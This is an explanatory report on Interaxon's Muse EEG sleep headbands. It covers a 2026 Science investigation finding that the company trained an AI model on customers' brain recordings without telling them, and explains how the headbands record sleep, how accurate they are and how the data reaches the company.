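# Muse sleep headband users and the use of their brain recordings to train AI

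## Muse headbands, their sleep users and the Science report

The Canadian company Interaxon makes and sells Muse headbands, which record the electrical activity of the wearer's brain during meditation and sleep. They are unrelated to Meta's AI agent of the same name. In November 2026, *Science* magazine reported that Interaxon had trained an artificial intelligence (AI) model on about 50,000 hours of customers' brain recordings without explicitly telling them. The company's privacy policy did not mention the practice, and Interaxon changed the policy after *Science* asked about it. The report follows users including Adnan Jinnah of Leicester, England, who has long worn a Muse to track his sleep.

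This account of the Science investigation comes entirely from press coverage. The main source is Bradbury (2026), *Muse sleep band users weren't told their brain data was training AI*, published on the blog of the security company Malwarebytes. Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* had appeared two days earlier, on 9 November, and Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026) followed on 12 November. The three agree on the main points, but they all retell the same Science article, and Tech Times UK also draws on Bradbury. Their agreement is therefore good evidence of what Science reported but little evidence that Science got it right. Interaxon's own reply is stronger evidence of that, because its chief marketing officer, Nadia Kumentas, acknowledged to the magazine that users should be explicitly informed.

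### EEG, neural data and brain foundation models

Electroencephalography, or EEG, records the brain's electrical activity from outside the head. Nerve cells signal to one another with electrical currents. One cell's current is too weak to detect through the skull, but when many cells near the brain's surface are active in rhythm, their currents add up and produce a voltage on the skin of some millionths of a volt. Electrodes on the scalp or forehead pick up this voltage, and a circuit amplifies it and measures it many times a second, producing a wavy line for each electrode. The waves are large and slow in deep sleep and smaller and faster in someone who is alert, so EEG tracks sleep more directly than the movement and pulse that a wristband measures.

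In this report, a session is one continuous use of the headband, whether ten minutes of meditation or a whole night, and a recording is the sensor data from a session. Users rarely look at recordings. The app shows them a report, which software produces from the recording and which might give, for example, the time spent in each stage of sleep. Interaxon's model was trained on recordings, which contain much more than the reports.

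"Neural data" is a legal term that several recent laws use for information measured from a person's nervous system by any device. *Protecting Brain Data Amid Rise in Neurotechnologies*, Mass General Brigham's summary of an article in the journal *Neurology* by the physician Michael Young and colleagues, covers data from implants, brain scans and consumer wearables together. It describes these data as often more sensitive than other health information and harder to de-identify, which means separating them from the person's identity by removing names and similar details.

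Legislators in the United States wanted a separate term to address a gap in the law. Montana's legislature acted because health privacy laws did not cover neurotechnology outside medical settings, according to IAPP's *Mind matters*. Its bill also declared that each human brain is unique and that neural data is specific to the individual it comes from. California and Colorado have their own laws, and Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* lists four US states and Chile as having passed laws to protect direct recordings of nerve activity. A Muse is non-medical under Montana's distinction, since Interaxon sells it as a general wellness product and states that it is not a medical device.

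A brain foundation model is a general AI model that learns from many people's brain recordings and that engineers then adapt to particular tasks. The older method was to build one model per task. To teach a computer to recognise deep sleep, researchers would show it nights of recordings that a trained person had slowly labelled by hand, and they would start again from nothing for the next task. Muse says on its website that researchers face hundreds of thousands of EEG charts, too many for anyone to review, so much of the data sits unlabelled and relatively unused.

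A foundation model gets round this shortage by training in two stages. It first trains on a large number of unlabelled recordings, learning how brain signals usually continue, which patterns occur together and how people differ. Engineers then adapt it to a particular task with a much smaller labelled set. The first stage needs a lot of data, which gives a headband company an advantage over a hospital laboratory. Bradbury says brainwave data is otherwise hard to obtain and therefore valuable. Interaxon's staff wrote in a talk abstract on a Microsoft web page that widespread consumer adoption had made it possible to collect extensive neural data outside the laboratory.

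Bradbury uses the usual example of what such a model might learn, the pattern of an epileptic seizure, only to illustrate the type of model. Tech Times UK notes that the investigation did not establish that Interaxon's model can detect seizures.

Interaxon calls its model the Foundational Brain Model, or FBM, and has never hidden it. In the press release for its 2025 headband, which the education policy centre NEPC quotes at length, the company credited the FBM with powering the device. In a later release, *Sleep, by Design*, from October 2025, it compared the FBM to the GPT models behind ChatGPT, saying the FBM learns the "language" of neural signals as those models learn language. A customer who read the company's press releases could therefore have known about the model more than a year before Science published its report. The complaint is about what the company told people in its privacy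 policy, where they would look for this information.

### Interaxon and its products

Interaxon is based in Toronto and dates its founding to 2007. The company's history page, *Our story*, lists Ariel Garten and Chris Aimone as co-founders of Muse, and Steve Mann, a University of Toronto engineering professor and wearable computing pioneer, as a co-founder of Interaxon. At the 2010 Winter Olympics, the company let visitors use EEG to control installations at the CN Tower, Niagara Falls and the Parliament buildings. It released its first headband in 2014.

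| Year | Headband | Sensors | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Muse | EEG | Live feedback during meditation |
| 2018 | Muse 2 | EEG, PPG | Tracking of heart, breath and stillness |
| 2019 | Muse S | EEG, PPG | Sleep tracking, in a more comfortable band |
| 2022 | Muse S (Gen 2) | EEG, PPG | Sleep Assist, which detects waking and guides the user back to sleep |
| 2025 | Muse S Athena | EEG, PPG, fNIRS | Tracking of oxygen levels in the brain |

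Photoplethysmography (PPG) tracks the pulse by shining light into the skin. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light to estimate blood oxygen near the brain's surface. The company describes Athena as the first wearable to combine fNIRS with EEG. Interaxon and the eyewear brand Smith also showed a pair of EEG sunglasses in 2017.

The 2019 Muse S is the headband in this list that matters most for training data, because customers can wear it while they sleep. An eight-hour night produces as much recording as 48 ten-minute meditations, so from 2019 onwards a customer could supply the company with far more brain data than before.

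The company's history page reports more than 500,000 members and more than 1 billion minutes of EEG, or about 16.7 million hours. Both are round marketing numbers, and the page does not define a member, so they allow only rough estimates. Taken at face value, they average about 33 hours per member, or roughly four nights of sleep. Recording time probably varies widely between members. Someone who wore the headband for eight hours on 200 nights would have 1,600 hours of recordings, nearly fifty times the average.

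According to Tom's Hardware, the investigation found that consumer neurotechnology companies had together accumulated tens of millions of hours of EEG. If Interaxon's count is right, the company could hold a substantial part of that.

Scientists also use the headbands. Interaxon cites more than 200 third-party studies and names Harvard, NASA and the Mayo Clinic among the institutions. The Mayo Clinic studies it describes include one of people in the months after a breast cancer diagnosis and one of frontline healthcare workers. Researchers normally explain to participants in such studies beforehand what they will do with the data. Someone who buys a headband in a shop has only the company's terms and privacy policy to explain this.

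Muse also publishes analyses of its customers under its own name. *Neue Analyse zeigt*, a German press release from July 2026, reported that in a small group of 189 users, the regularity of their training predicted sharper attention better than their age or the amount of training did. Training a general model on recordings is a different use, because the recordings help shape a product that the company can keep developing and selling.

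### The people who wear it to sleep

In the October 2025 release Kumentas said that nearly half of Muse S customers come to the company to better understand and improve their sleep. The figure covers buyers of the Muse S models only, and the release does not explain how the company arrived at it. Still, it fits the direction of the products. The same release announced several additions for sleepers:

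- Deep Sleep Stimulation plays quiet sounds, such as pink noise, timed to the wearer's brain activity during deep sleep. It extends an earlier feature, Digital Sleeping Pills, that helps people to fall asleep.
- AI Coach turns the night's signals into advice in plain language.
- Smart Alarm and Smart Nap pick the moment to wake the user.

All of these need software to analyse the wearer's brain signals, and for the sound cues and the alarm this has to happen while the person sleeps. Anyone who switches on a feature that plays sounds in time with their brain waves must expect a computer to read those waves, but they may not expect the company to keep the recording and use it to train a general model. The analysis provides the service they bought, while the training serves the company and its future customers, and perhaps the same user later if the features improve.

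In *I tested the Muse Sleep Headband*, the reviewer Jones (2026) wore a $474 Athena for a week and reported going from wired to sleepy within minutes. One person's experience tells us more about why people buy the device than about how well it works. The company's chief executive, Jean-Michel Fournier, said in the October release that sleep is "something we turn into medicine", and the release claims "clinical-grade accuracy" for the reading of brain activity. The history page carries the usual disclaimer that Muse is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease. A customer might reasonably think that the data had a legal standing similar to that of a medical record, but in Montana's account the law did not give it that standing.

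Jinnah is one of these users and has long used the headband for sleep. The industry that sells it is growing fast. According to CFG's *Neurotech consumer market atlas*, dedicated consumer firms make up 60% of the neurotechnology sector worldwide and have outnumbered medical firms since 2018. North America has 48% of the consumer firms and is particularly strong in wellness uses such as sleep, relaxation and focus.

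### The investigation

The Interaxon story is a piece of journalism from the news section of *Science*, a journal best known for its research papers. Bradbury describes a year-long investigation, and Tom's Hardware reports that *Science* carried it out with the AI Accountability Network of the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit organisation that supports journalism.

The network gives reporters money, training and help with data for investigations of AI. Pulitzer Center's *New Cohort of Fellows Will Ask the 'Tough Questions' About AI* (2025) announced eight fellows on 24 October 2025, each with ten months to work. One of them, Jonathan Moens, was working with Science. Moens is an independent investigative journalist in Rome. According to Pulitzer Center's *Jonathan Moens*, a biography on one of the centre's sites, he combines traditional reporting with freedom-of-information requests, court documents,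 trade data and similar open sources. The announcement gives no topic for his fellowship, but Moens is probably the reporter because the network, the magazine and the dates all match.

The Pulitzer Center also has a page for a project on the subject, *The Global Harvesting of Brain Data*. The page opens by listing data that technology companies already collect, including location, browsing history, contacts, heart rate and DNA, and then adds brain data to the list. The reporters reviewed 57 companies that collect brain data, and Tom's Hardware describes Interaxon as one of several that were using customers' recordings to develop brain foundation models.

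Before the Science investigation, the Neurorights Foundation, a nonprofit in New York, had analysed the data policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies in 2024. According to Scientific American, nearly all of the companies had complete control over the data that users provided, and most could do as they pleased with it, including sell it. That analysis covered what the companies' policies allowed. The Science investigation added a case in which a named company had used the recordings to train AI, and gave the approximate number of hours.

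## What the headband records during a night's sleep

Three Muse models can record a whole night: the original Muse S, the Gen 2 and Athena. Each picks up brain activity through four electrodes. Sleep laboratories name electrode positions by the international 10–20 system, in which letters give the region of the head, odd numbers mean left, even numbers mean right and z means the midline. Two of the electrodes are on the forehead, at AF7 and AF8, and two are behind the ears, at TP9 and TP10. A fifth contact, at FPz in the middle of the forehead, serves as the reference. Each of the four channels records the voltage between one electrode and FPz.

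Muse advertises seven EEG sensors, but only four of them provide channels. *Effect of neurofeedback-assisted mindfulness training on migraine severity* (Zahri-Haidar, Garcia-Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the seven as the four electrodes, the reference, and two more forehead contacts that reduce electrical noise.

The forehead suits dry electrodes because it has no hair. *Practical flow state detection* (2026), which used a Muse S to study people playing games, analysed only the forehead electrodes, AF7 and AF8, because they generally have better contact with the skin. *Assessing the performance of a portable electroencephalographic sleep monitor* (Lanthier, Foti and colleagues, 2025), the main outside test of the Muse S, instead places these electrodes at Fp1 and Fp2, a little nearer the midline. A cloth band will shift by about that much from night to night. According to *Improving neuroimaging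 headgear placement robustness using facial-landmark-guided augmented reality*, inconsistent placement affects signal quality and makes recordings harder to compare over time.

### Voltage, sampling and the three sleep models

The headband measures each channel 256 times a second, which is fast enough to capture waves of up to 128 cycles a second (hertz, or Hz). The waves that define sleep stages mostly lie below 16 Hz. The laboratory equipment in Lanthier's study sampled at the same rate as the headband.

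The headband stores each measurement as a whole number. muse-rs, a free program by Eugene Hauptmann that decodes the data stream, includes the conversion from these numbers to voltage. On the older models, each number has 12 bits, which allows 4,096 levels about 0.49 microvolts (µV, millionths of a volt) apart. The full range is therefore about 2,000 µV, matching the 2 millivolts in Muse's specification sheet for its first headband. Athena uses 14 bits, which allows 16,384 levels about 0.09 µV apart.

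Muse says the extra bits let Athena capture subtler shifts in brainwaves. Smaller measurement steps help only if the electrical noise is also low, and the first headband's noise was 2 µV according to its specification sheet, about four times the size of the older steps. Muse says a new amplifier has significantly reduced interference in Athena but gives no figure. The older resolution was already fine enough to record the large waves of deep sleep.

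| | Muse S and Gen 2 | Athena |
|---|---|---|
| EEG channels | 4 | 4 |
| Extra inputs for added electrodes | 2 (Gen 2) | 4 |
| EEG samples per second | 256 | 256 |
| EEG resolution | 12 bits | 14 bits |
| Electrode material | Silver ink (Gen 2) | Silver-thread fabric |
| Optical pulse sensor | 64 samples per second | 64 samples per second |
| Movement sensors | 52 samples per second | 52 samples per second |
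| fNIRS | No | Yes, 64 samples per second |

*Smart Wearable EEG Devices* (Kosnacova, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) lists Athena's EEG at 20 bits, which conflicts with this table. Muse and muse-rs both give 14 bits for the EEG and 20 for the optical sensor, so the review's figure is probably the one for the optical sensor.

The change from the Muse S to the Gen 2 was smaller. In a release carried by ANSA (2021), Interaxon claimed a better signal, a fit for more head sizes and up to 50% less charging time. The company was selling the Gen 2 on its website by October 2021 and planned to add Amazon in 2022, which is probably why sources give both years as the launch date.

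### Pulse, movement and blood oxygen

The optical pulse sensor measures how much of its light comes back from the forehead. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin, where it absorbs some of the light and lowers the reading. The Muse 2 has the same sensors as the Muse S, and *Muse2 EEG-Band Datenlogger* (Reuter and Wittmann, 2021) shows three streams from its optical sensor: infrared light, red light and room light. Software can use the room-light stream to correct the other two. The app works out heart rate from the pulse.

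Two sensors track movement. The accelerometer measures acceleration in three directions, including the constant pull of gravity, so its readings show which way up the head is. The gyroscope measures rotation. The app uses both to detect when a sleeper turns over and how long they spend on each side. Muse's *Don’t just track sleep. Shape it* shows an example of someone who spent 63% of the night on their right side. The accelerometer also picks up the slight rocking of the head with each breath. A night's recording includes the sleeper's heartbeat, breathing rhythm and posture as well as their EEG.

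Athena's fNIRS sends near-infrared light through skin and bone into the outer layer of the brain, and some of it scatters back out. Blood absorbs this light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so changes in the returning light indicate changes in oxygen supply under the forehead. Athena has five optodes, the points where light enters or leaves the skin. Blood supply changes over seconds, much more slowly than the electrical signal. Muse presents fNIRS mainly as a measure of mental effort in waking exercises, and says on its product page that the overnight sleep tracking uses EEG.

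A separate measurement also uses light to estimate blood oxygen saturation (SpO₂), the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. SpO₂ falls when someone repeatedly stops breathing, as happens in sleep apnoea. In its launch release for Athena, Muse said the headband could monitor SpO₂ better than a wrist or finger sensor "to detect early signs of sleep apnea". The research seems to be at an earlier stage. Carleton University's *MUSE (Interaxon) project story* (February 2026) announced a project to study whether Athena's sensors can help to detect apnoea patterns at home.

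### How sleep appears in the signal

When someone lies awake with their eyes closed, their EEG usually shows the alpha rhythm, a regular wave of 8 to 13 Hz that is strongest at the back of the head. As they drift off, small, irregular waves replace this rhythm. Sleep technologists call this first stage of sleep N1. It is short and looks a lot like both drowsy wakefulness and the next stage.

Sleep spindles and K-complexes mark the next stage, N2. A sleep spindle is a burst of waves at about 11 to 16 Hz that swells and fades within a second or two. A K-complex is a single large wave that goes sharply down and then up. Apps usually report N1 and N2 together as light sleep.

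Deep sleep, or N3, has slow waves, which occur about once a second as large groups of brain cells fall silent and become active again together. Under the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's scoring rules, a slow wave must exceed 75 µV, and a 30-second window counts as deep sleep if such waves fill at least a fifth of it. The headband's layout affects how large these waves appear. FPz is only a few centimetres from AF7 and AF8, so a wave that spreads across the whole forehead raises the voltage at all three points and partly cancels out of the forehead channels. The channels from behind the ears span a greater distance and should show the wave closer to full size.

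REM sleep, when most vivid dreaming happens, is harder to identify from brain waves alone because its brain waves resemble those of N1. A laboratory therefore also uses electrodes beside the eyes, which dart about in this stage, and on the chin, where the muscles go slack. The headband has neither, but its forehead electrodes also detect eye movements. The front of the eyeball is electrically positive compared with the back, so when both eyes turn left, the voltage rises at AF7 and falls at AF8.

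In an ordinary EEG test, eye movements contaminate the recording, as do the fast, jagged signals from a clenched jaw or a tensed neck. *How is a psychotherapeutic process like a psychedelic drug?* notes that Muse readings vary more than those of a medical-grade device because of head movements and blinks. In sleep recordings, some of this contamination is useful. Lanthier and colleagues had participants blink in set sequences before lights-out, then matched the blinks in the two recordings to check that they lined up in time.

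### How software turns 30-second windows into sleep stages

Sleep staging divides the night into 30-second windows, called epochs, and labels each one. The length is a convention from the days of paper charts. At 256 samples a second, each epoch contains 7,680 values per channel, or 30,720 across all four channels.

*Morning Appointment Time Rather Than Training Load Affects Sleep*, a study of young rugby players, describes a two-step method for identifying sleep stages with another headband, the Dreem 3. The software first calculates how much of the signal's power in each window falls into each of four frequency bands, from slow waves of 0.5 to 4 Hz to fast ones of 15 to 30 Hz. It then uses these measurements to classify the window as wake, light sleep, deep sleep or REM sleep. A window with most of its power below 4 Hz is probably deep sleep.

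Interaxon's software uses deep neural networks, according to *Automated Sleep Staging on Wearable EEG Enables Sleep Analysis at Scale* (Abou Jaoude, Ravi and colleagues, 2023). Such a network receives many windows that people have already labelled and adjusts itself until its own labels match theirs. In the process it learns which features of the signal matter, so an engineer does not need to choose the measurements in advance.

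Muse's *Revolutionizing sleep monitoring* explains where those labels came from. Two registered sleep technologists staged 200 overnight Muse S recordings from 147 people. The company trained the software on 126 of the recordings, tuned it on 33 and tested it on the other 41. In the test recordings, the software's staging matched the technologists' in 86% of windows.

The technologists had only the Muse recordings, with no laboratory recording of the same night. The test therefore measured whether the software interprets the headband's signal as an expert would, but it could not show whether the signal lacked something a laboratory recording would have captured.

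Sleep staging also arrived later than the hardware, with no change to the electrodes. Muse's *Hack Your Brain To A Better Sleep* announced sleep stages and sleeping position as new features for the Muse S, with deep sleep insights to follow in January 2021. Once a company has a recording, new software can extract more information from it than the customer expected when they made it.

### The size of one night

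Four EEG channels at 256 samples a second produce 1,024 values a second, or 29,491,200 over eight hours. Before any compression or labelling, these take up about 44 megabytes at 12 bits each, or about 52 megabytes at Athena's 14 bits. The movement sensors add about 9 million values. In the fullest optical mode that muse-rs lists, with 16 channels at 64 samples a second, Athena would produce as many optical values as EEG values.

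Eight hours contain 960 windows, so the app's sleep-stage chart reduces 29.5 million measurements to 960 labels. These labels leave out details such as the shape of each spindle and the size of each slow wave.

By the same arithmetic, the 50,000 hours in the Science report equal 6,250 eight-hour nights, or about 276 gigabytes of EEG, which would fit on a laptop. On its sleep page, Muse advertises "6,200 nights of EEG data" behind its Smart Wakeup alarm. The two totals are close, but Muse's figure is marked "source to confirm" and the match may be a coincidence.

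### How well it agrees with a sleep laboratory

Lanthier and colleagues had 56 adults each spend one night in an Ottawa laboratory, wearing a Muse S and a full set of polysomnography sensors at the same time. A technologist staged the laboratory recordings by hand without seeing the headband's results, and Interaxon's software staged the headband's recordings. The study appeared online in December 2025 and is in the 2026 volume of *SLEEP Advances*.

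The main result is a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. Kappa measures agreement beyond what two scorers would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

More than half the night is light sleep, so two scorers who guessed "light" most of the time would often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. In Interaxon's own test, the 86% agreement came with a kappa of 0.78, which implies chance agreement of about 36%, since (0.86 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) is about 0.78. By convention, researchers call a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect".

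| Stage | Kappa | Laboratory-scored windows that the headband also found | Average minutes, laboratory | Average minutes, headband |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake (minutes after first falling asleep) | 0.84 | 79% | 44 | 41 |
| Light sleep | 0.41 (N1), 0.75 (N2) | 86% | 253 | 238 |
| Deep sleep | 0.77 | 88% | 60 | 75 |
| REM sleep | 0.85 | 92% | 73 | 80 |

These are good results for four dry electrodes. Results were best for REM, even though the headband has no electrodes beside the eyes. They were worst for N1, but Lanthier and colleagues point out that human scorers also disagree most about that stage. Lanthier and colleagues could also see spindles, K-complexes and slow waves in the headband's signal, although they judged this by eye and left exact measurements to later work.

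Muse's shop summarizes the study as "88 to 96% agreement with polysomnography". Those figures are the study's accuracies for each stage taken separately, so they also count every window that both methods agree is not that stage. Deep sleep filled about 13% of the time in bed, so software that never reported deep sleep would still be about 87% accurate for that stage. Combining the study's averages, with light sleep as a single stage, gives a fairer overall figure of roughly 86% of windows on which the headband and the technologist agreed. They disagreed on about an hour of a seven-and-a-half-hour night.

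The shop also makes this claim about Athena. The headband in the study accepted two extra channels, as the Gen 2 does, while Athena accepts four. The result may well apply to Athena too, since the electrodes sit in the same places, but this study did not test that.

For someone who checks their deep sleep every morning, the spread of the errors matters more than the average error. The headband reported 15 minutes too much deep sleep on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 21 minutes. If the errors are normally distributed, about 95% of them lie between 25 minutes too little and 56 minutes too much, which is a wide range when the average person had an hour of deep sleep. A ten-minute change from one night to the next is probably not worth thinking about, but a trend over many weeks could be.

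The headband also missed about a fifth of the windows in which people were awake. Many people buy it because they sleep badly, but its errors in measuring sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep, were larger for people who slept worse.

Conditions in the study were better than in most bedrooms because technicians fitted the headbands. The researchers still had to discard nine of the 56 nights (16%) because the signal was poor, so all the results above come from the other 47. The average participant was 32 years old. Only one technologist scored the laboratory recordings, and only once, so the study did not measure how much a second expert would have disagreed. The researchers also saw signal quality fall after 14 to 20 nights of use, apparently from poor skin contact or wear, and moistening the electrodes sometimes helped. A long-term user passes 20 nights within the first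 month, though Muse says Athena's silver-thread electrodes last longer.

Eight of the 47 participants had a breathing disorder such as sleep apnoea, and the headband staged their sleep about as well, with a kappa of 0.74. This does not mean that it detected the disorder. Muse's summary of the study includes the same distinction in what looks like an editor's note left in by accident: "Keep this phrased as signal agreement only, with no apnea-detection implication."

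Interaxon supplied headbands for the study but did not fund it. The money came from a research award held by Rébecca Robillard, the corresponding author. The company saw none of the laboratory data except the times of lights-off and lights-on. Other ties are closer, however. Months before the study appeared, Robillard praised Muse headbands as "becoming a game changer" in Interaxon's launch release for Athena. The Royal, the Ottawa mental health centre where the team works, also supports the apnoea project that Carleton University announced. None of this is a reason to doubt the numbers, and the paper reports its failures openly, but a replication by a group unconnected to the company would be more useful than another test by the same team.

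### What four electrodes miss

A headband that sits on the forehead and behind the ears covers the rest of the head poorly. Kosnacova and colleagues identify the back of the head as the main gap in headbands' coverage generally. The alpha rhythm is strongest there, and its disappearance is one of the clearest signs of falling asleep, which may partly explain why the Muse S has difficulty detecting N1. The laboratory in Ottawa used electrodes over the front, middle and back of the scalp, and four on the legs, which can reveal the repeated kicks that disturb some people's sleep. Dry electrodes also make a weaker electrical connection than electrodes with gel, and movement disturbs them more.

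The headband also cannot read thoughts. *Analysis of artifacts in EEG signals for building BCIs* (2020), a work on brain–computer interfaces, lists this among the things a Muse cannot do, and the physics supports it, because each electrode picks up only the blurred sum of many cells' activity. The signal can show whether someone is alert, drowsy or deeply asleep, but most of the detail that distinguishes one thought from another is lost before it reaches the skin.

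For Muse's Dream Recall feature, the headband detects REM sleep and wakes the sleeper, who then has to remember the dream because the recording shows only that they were probably having one. Blurring of the signal obscures general facts about the sleeper much less than it obscures thoughts. When Interaxon ran its sleep-staging software on 1,020 recordings, for instance, older people had less deep sleep and less REM sleep.

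## How a recording travels from the headband to the company

A night's recording goes from the headband to the user's phone, and from there to Interaxon. Muse describes the first step in its instructions. The best evidence for the second comes from researchers who worked with the company's stored recordings and described what they found.

| Step | Data | Holder | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
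| Headband to phone | Live sensor readings | User | Company guide, outside reviewer |
| Phone to company | Full four-channel EEG | Interaxon | Research paper with a company co-founder among its authors |
| Sleep report | Stages, score, heart rate, position | User and Interaxon | Company guide, partly inference |
| Storage | Many nights linked to one user, for at least 17 months | Interaxon | Inference from the same paper |

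### From the headband to the phone

Muse's starter guide for the Muse S describes how to record a night's sleep. The user installs the Muse app, creates an account, and turns on Bluetooth and location services so that the phone can find the headband. For years, Android phones required location services for any Bluetooth search, so this step alone does not show that Interaxon logs where people sleep. The app then checks the sensors, calibrates for a minute, and tracks the user, even while the audio is paused, until they tap "Stop Tracking" in the morning.

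The headband sends its readings over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, as it takes them. *Muse S Athena Review* lists the need for a constant Bluetooth connection among the device's drawbacks. The EEG uses little bandwidth, about 1.5 kilobytes a second on the older models.

A weak Bluetooth connection leaves gaps in the recording. In *Do try this at home*, Banville, Abou Jaoude and colleagues (2024) tried to predict people's ages from Muse recordings and had to estimate the values lost in missing Bluetooth packets from the readings on either side. The phone probably receives the only copy of the night's recording, since the app could have used a backup on the headband to repair the gaps.

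During a Sleep Journey, one of its guided audio programmes, the app warns of a poor signal only in the first two minutes, because Muse does not want to disturb someone who is falling asleep. A recording can therefore contain long stretches of poor signal that the sleeper never hears about.

In the morning the app asks how refreshed the user feels and offers a journal for dreams, late-night thoughts and "things that are keeping you up". The user then reviews the results and taps save. The app now has written notes on the night as well as the sensor data, under an account that identifies the user.

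### From the phone to Interaxon

The work by Banville and colleagues shows that Interaxon has collected the EEG itself, though it could in principle collect only the finished report, which is tiny, and leave the EEG on the phone. The researchers took their recordings from the company's database of Muse users, who had made them at home with the ordinary app on iPhones and Android devices. One set contained one night from each of 1,020 people, averaging 7.6 hours, with all four channels at the full 256 samples a second.

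These recordings were also uncleaned, so the researchers had to filter out mains hum and interference at frequencies specific to the headband's electronics. That noise would not have remained if software had already reduced the night to sleep stages or averages for each frequency band. Muse co-founder Chris Aimone co-wrote the paper, so the description of the database comes from people in a position to know.

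In the launch release for Athena, Robillard, of the Ottawa sleep study, also praised "remote access to both raw and scored EEG data after each recording". This is some evidence that the app uploads recordings, since a researcher can open one from elsewhere only if the app has sent it somewhere. Research users may have a special arrangement, however, so the database is better evidence of what happens to an ordinary customer's recordings.

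The people in the database lived on six continents, including Europe, so their recordings are unlikely to have come from a small local trial. The app probably uploads recordings routinely. It is unclear from the evidence whether it does so during the night or afterwards, whether it sends sessions that the user never saves, or whether users can switch uploading off.

It is also unclear how much other sensor data Interaxon receives from ordinary users. Banville and colleagues analysed only EEG. Carleton University's apnoea project plans to use pulse, blood oxygen, movement and fNIRS data from Athena as well, so researchers can evidently obtain these signals. Interaxon may collect them from customers too, but the Carleton project does not establish that because it has its own arrangements.

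Users normally create an account during set-up, and the starter guide describes no way to skip this step. They enter their age when they create a profile. Banville and colleagues warn that some users may have given a false age, and the researchers had no information about anyone's medical conditions. They could still select recordings with an even spread of ages, and they reported the share of women in each set. So the database held some personal details alongside the brain signals, even in the form that Interaxon calls anonymised.

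### Turning the night into a report

Muse's guide does not describe where the software runs. The phone probably does the analysis for features that respond during the night, such as Digital Sleeping Pills, because a lost internet connection would otherwise interrupt them.

The full sleep staging could run on the phone or on a server. Banville and colleagues ran staging software on overnight recordings already in the database, so the company can reanalyse a recording without the user's phone.

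Along with the sleep stages, the report gives a score out of 100, which the software calculates from time awake in bed, total sleep, deep sleep and REM sleep. Muse says its users average about 75, so the company must have gathered scores from many users and therefore receives at least some derived measures as well as the EEG.

The results can also go to another company. A user wrote in a review on Muse's App Store page that the app was sending sleep data to Apple Health, the iPhone's store of health information. These data were presumably sleep times or stages, not the EEG.

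### Storage and deletion

Banville and colleagues also followed eight people over periods of 153 to 529 days to see how stable their age predictions were. Four people supplied 539 nights of sleep, and the other four supplied 497 meditation sessions. Interaxon can therefore link one person's recordings across many months, even in a database without names. It also keeps recordings for at least 529 days, or about 17 months, because the oldest recording in the longest series still existed when the newest one arrived.

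That is a minimum, and the maximum could be much longer. One committed user can also add a lot of data. The four sleepers' nights total about 4,100 hours, compared with about 7,800 from the 1,020 people who contributed one night each. A long-term user such as Jinnah could have a series of recordings like those of the four sleepers.

Interaxon controls who else sees the recordings. According to the study, its data are not public because of the company's privacy policy. Outside scientists need a formal data-sharing agreement with Interaxon to obtain them.

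It is unclear which country the servers are in, how long Interaxon may keep a recording, and what it removes when someone deletes their account. Interaxon is based in Toronto but could rent servers anywhere. *Impact of Meditation Device Use on Quality of Life*, a study of patients recovering from surgery for excess cortisol, mentions a cloud server approved under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, without naming its owner. The patients were supposed to meditate with a Muse 2 for ten minutes a day for three months. The researchers checked the server to see whether they had, so it held at least a log of each patient's sessions.

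The effect of deleting an account is harder to assess because there may be several copies of a recording. Removing the app would presumably erase the copy on the phone but not the company's copy. According to Bradbury, Interaxon removed names and email addresses from the recordings before it trained its model, which implies that it had previously held them together. If Interaxon kept a code linking the nameless copy to the account, it could find and delete both copies. Without the code, it could not tell which nameless recordings belonged to the person who asked. The available evidence does not show whether Interaxon kept such a code.

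Robillard had access to raw recordings, but users have had trouble getting copies of their own. In *Sleep monitoring and analysis*, a thread on the forum of a separate app called Mind Monitor, alanK had bought a Muse S to understand two sleep disorders but could not download the data from the Muse app. In *Has anyone been able to export past meditation session history*, a discussion among people who track their own health, one user wanted to show sleep sessions to a physician. The best method anyone suggested was to take two screenshots of each session and join them. These are individual complaints, and Muse may have improved its export since.

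### Studies and partner services

A study that lends out headbands can set its own rules. The Canadian Longitudinal Study on Aging (CLSA) asks consenting participants to wear a Muse for three nights in a row every three years. According to CLSA's *Muse Headband & Wrist ActiGraph*, staff supply a locked tablet to capture the data, and they label the recordings with an ID number instead of a name. The study encrypts the data and keeps it on servers at McMaster University. Participants can stop at any time, but they cannot see most of their data or keep a copy.

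These terms are much clearer than the ones a shop customer gets, but CLSA's description of how the data is stored does not rule out that the recordings pass through Interaxon's servers on their way to McMaster. The study's troubleshooting advice is to restart the tablet if there are problems with the "Muse app", so the tablet seems to run Interaxon's software, perhaps in a special version.

Other research takes place inside the consumer app. In *Inside the Intuitive Mind*, Aroa (2026) announced a study of intuition and mediumship by the Institute of Noetic Sciences, which investigates consciousness and claims of psychic ability. Muse owners find the study in the app under "Test Your Intuition". The study takes about half an hour and includes a seven-minute survey about participants' personality and experiences. Interaxon very probably handles the brain recordings, since its app collects them.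 Aroa describes the tasks in detail but doesn't say who stores the survey answers.

Myndlift uses the headband to sell neurofeedback, a form of training in which people try to change their brain activity while software shows them how they are doing. Under Myndlift's *Terms of Service*, its app records and processes the EEG, a practitioner supervises the sessions, and Interaxon is a third-party supplier of the headband. The recording can therefore reach Myndlift without passing through Interaxon's servers, and probably does, although the terms do not expressly rule out sharing it, and a separate notice covers privacy.

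Customers who use Myndlift to avoid Interaxon are covered by Myndlift's privacy rules instead, and a company can still reuse their data. Muse has publicised a Myndlift study that looked back at data from 593 participants to see whether remote neurofeedback had improved their mental health. Myndlift's terms also allow it to transfer the agreement to a new owner after a merger or acquisition, with notice to the customer but without their consent.

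### Software that reads the headband directly

The most reliable way to keep a recording off Interaxon's servers is to record without the Muse app. Any program that can decode the headband's Bluetooth signal can save the readings on the user's phone or computer. The free program muse-rs does this, and Mind Monitor can save the EEG and movement readings to a file. *Practical flow state detection* used software from another company, Petal Technology, to stream EEG from 29 people's Muse S sessions straight to a PC.

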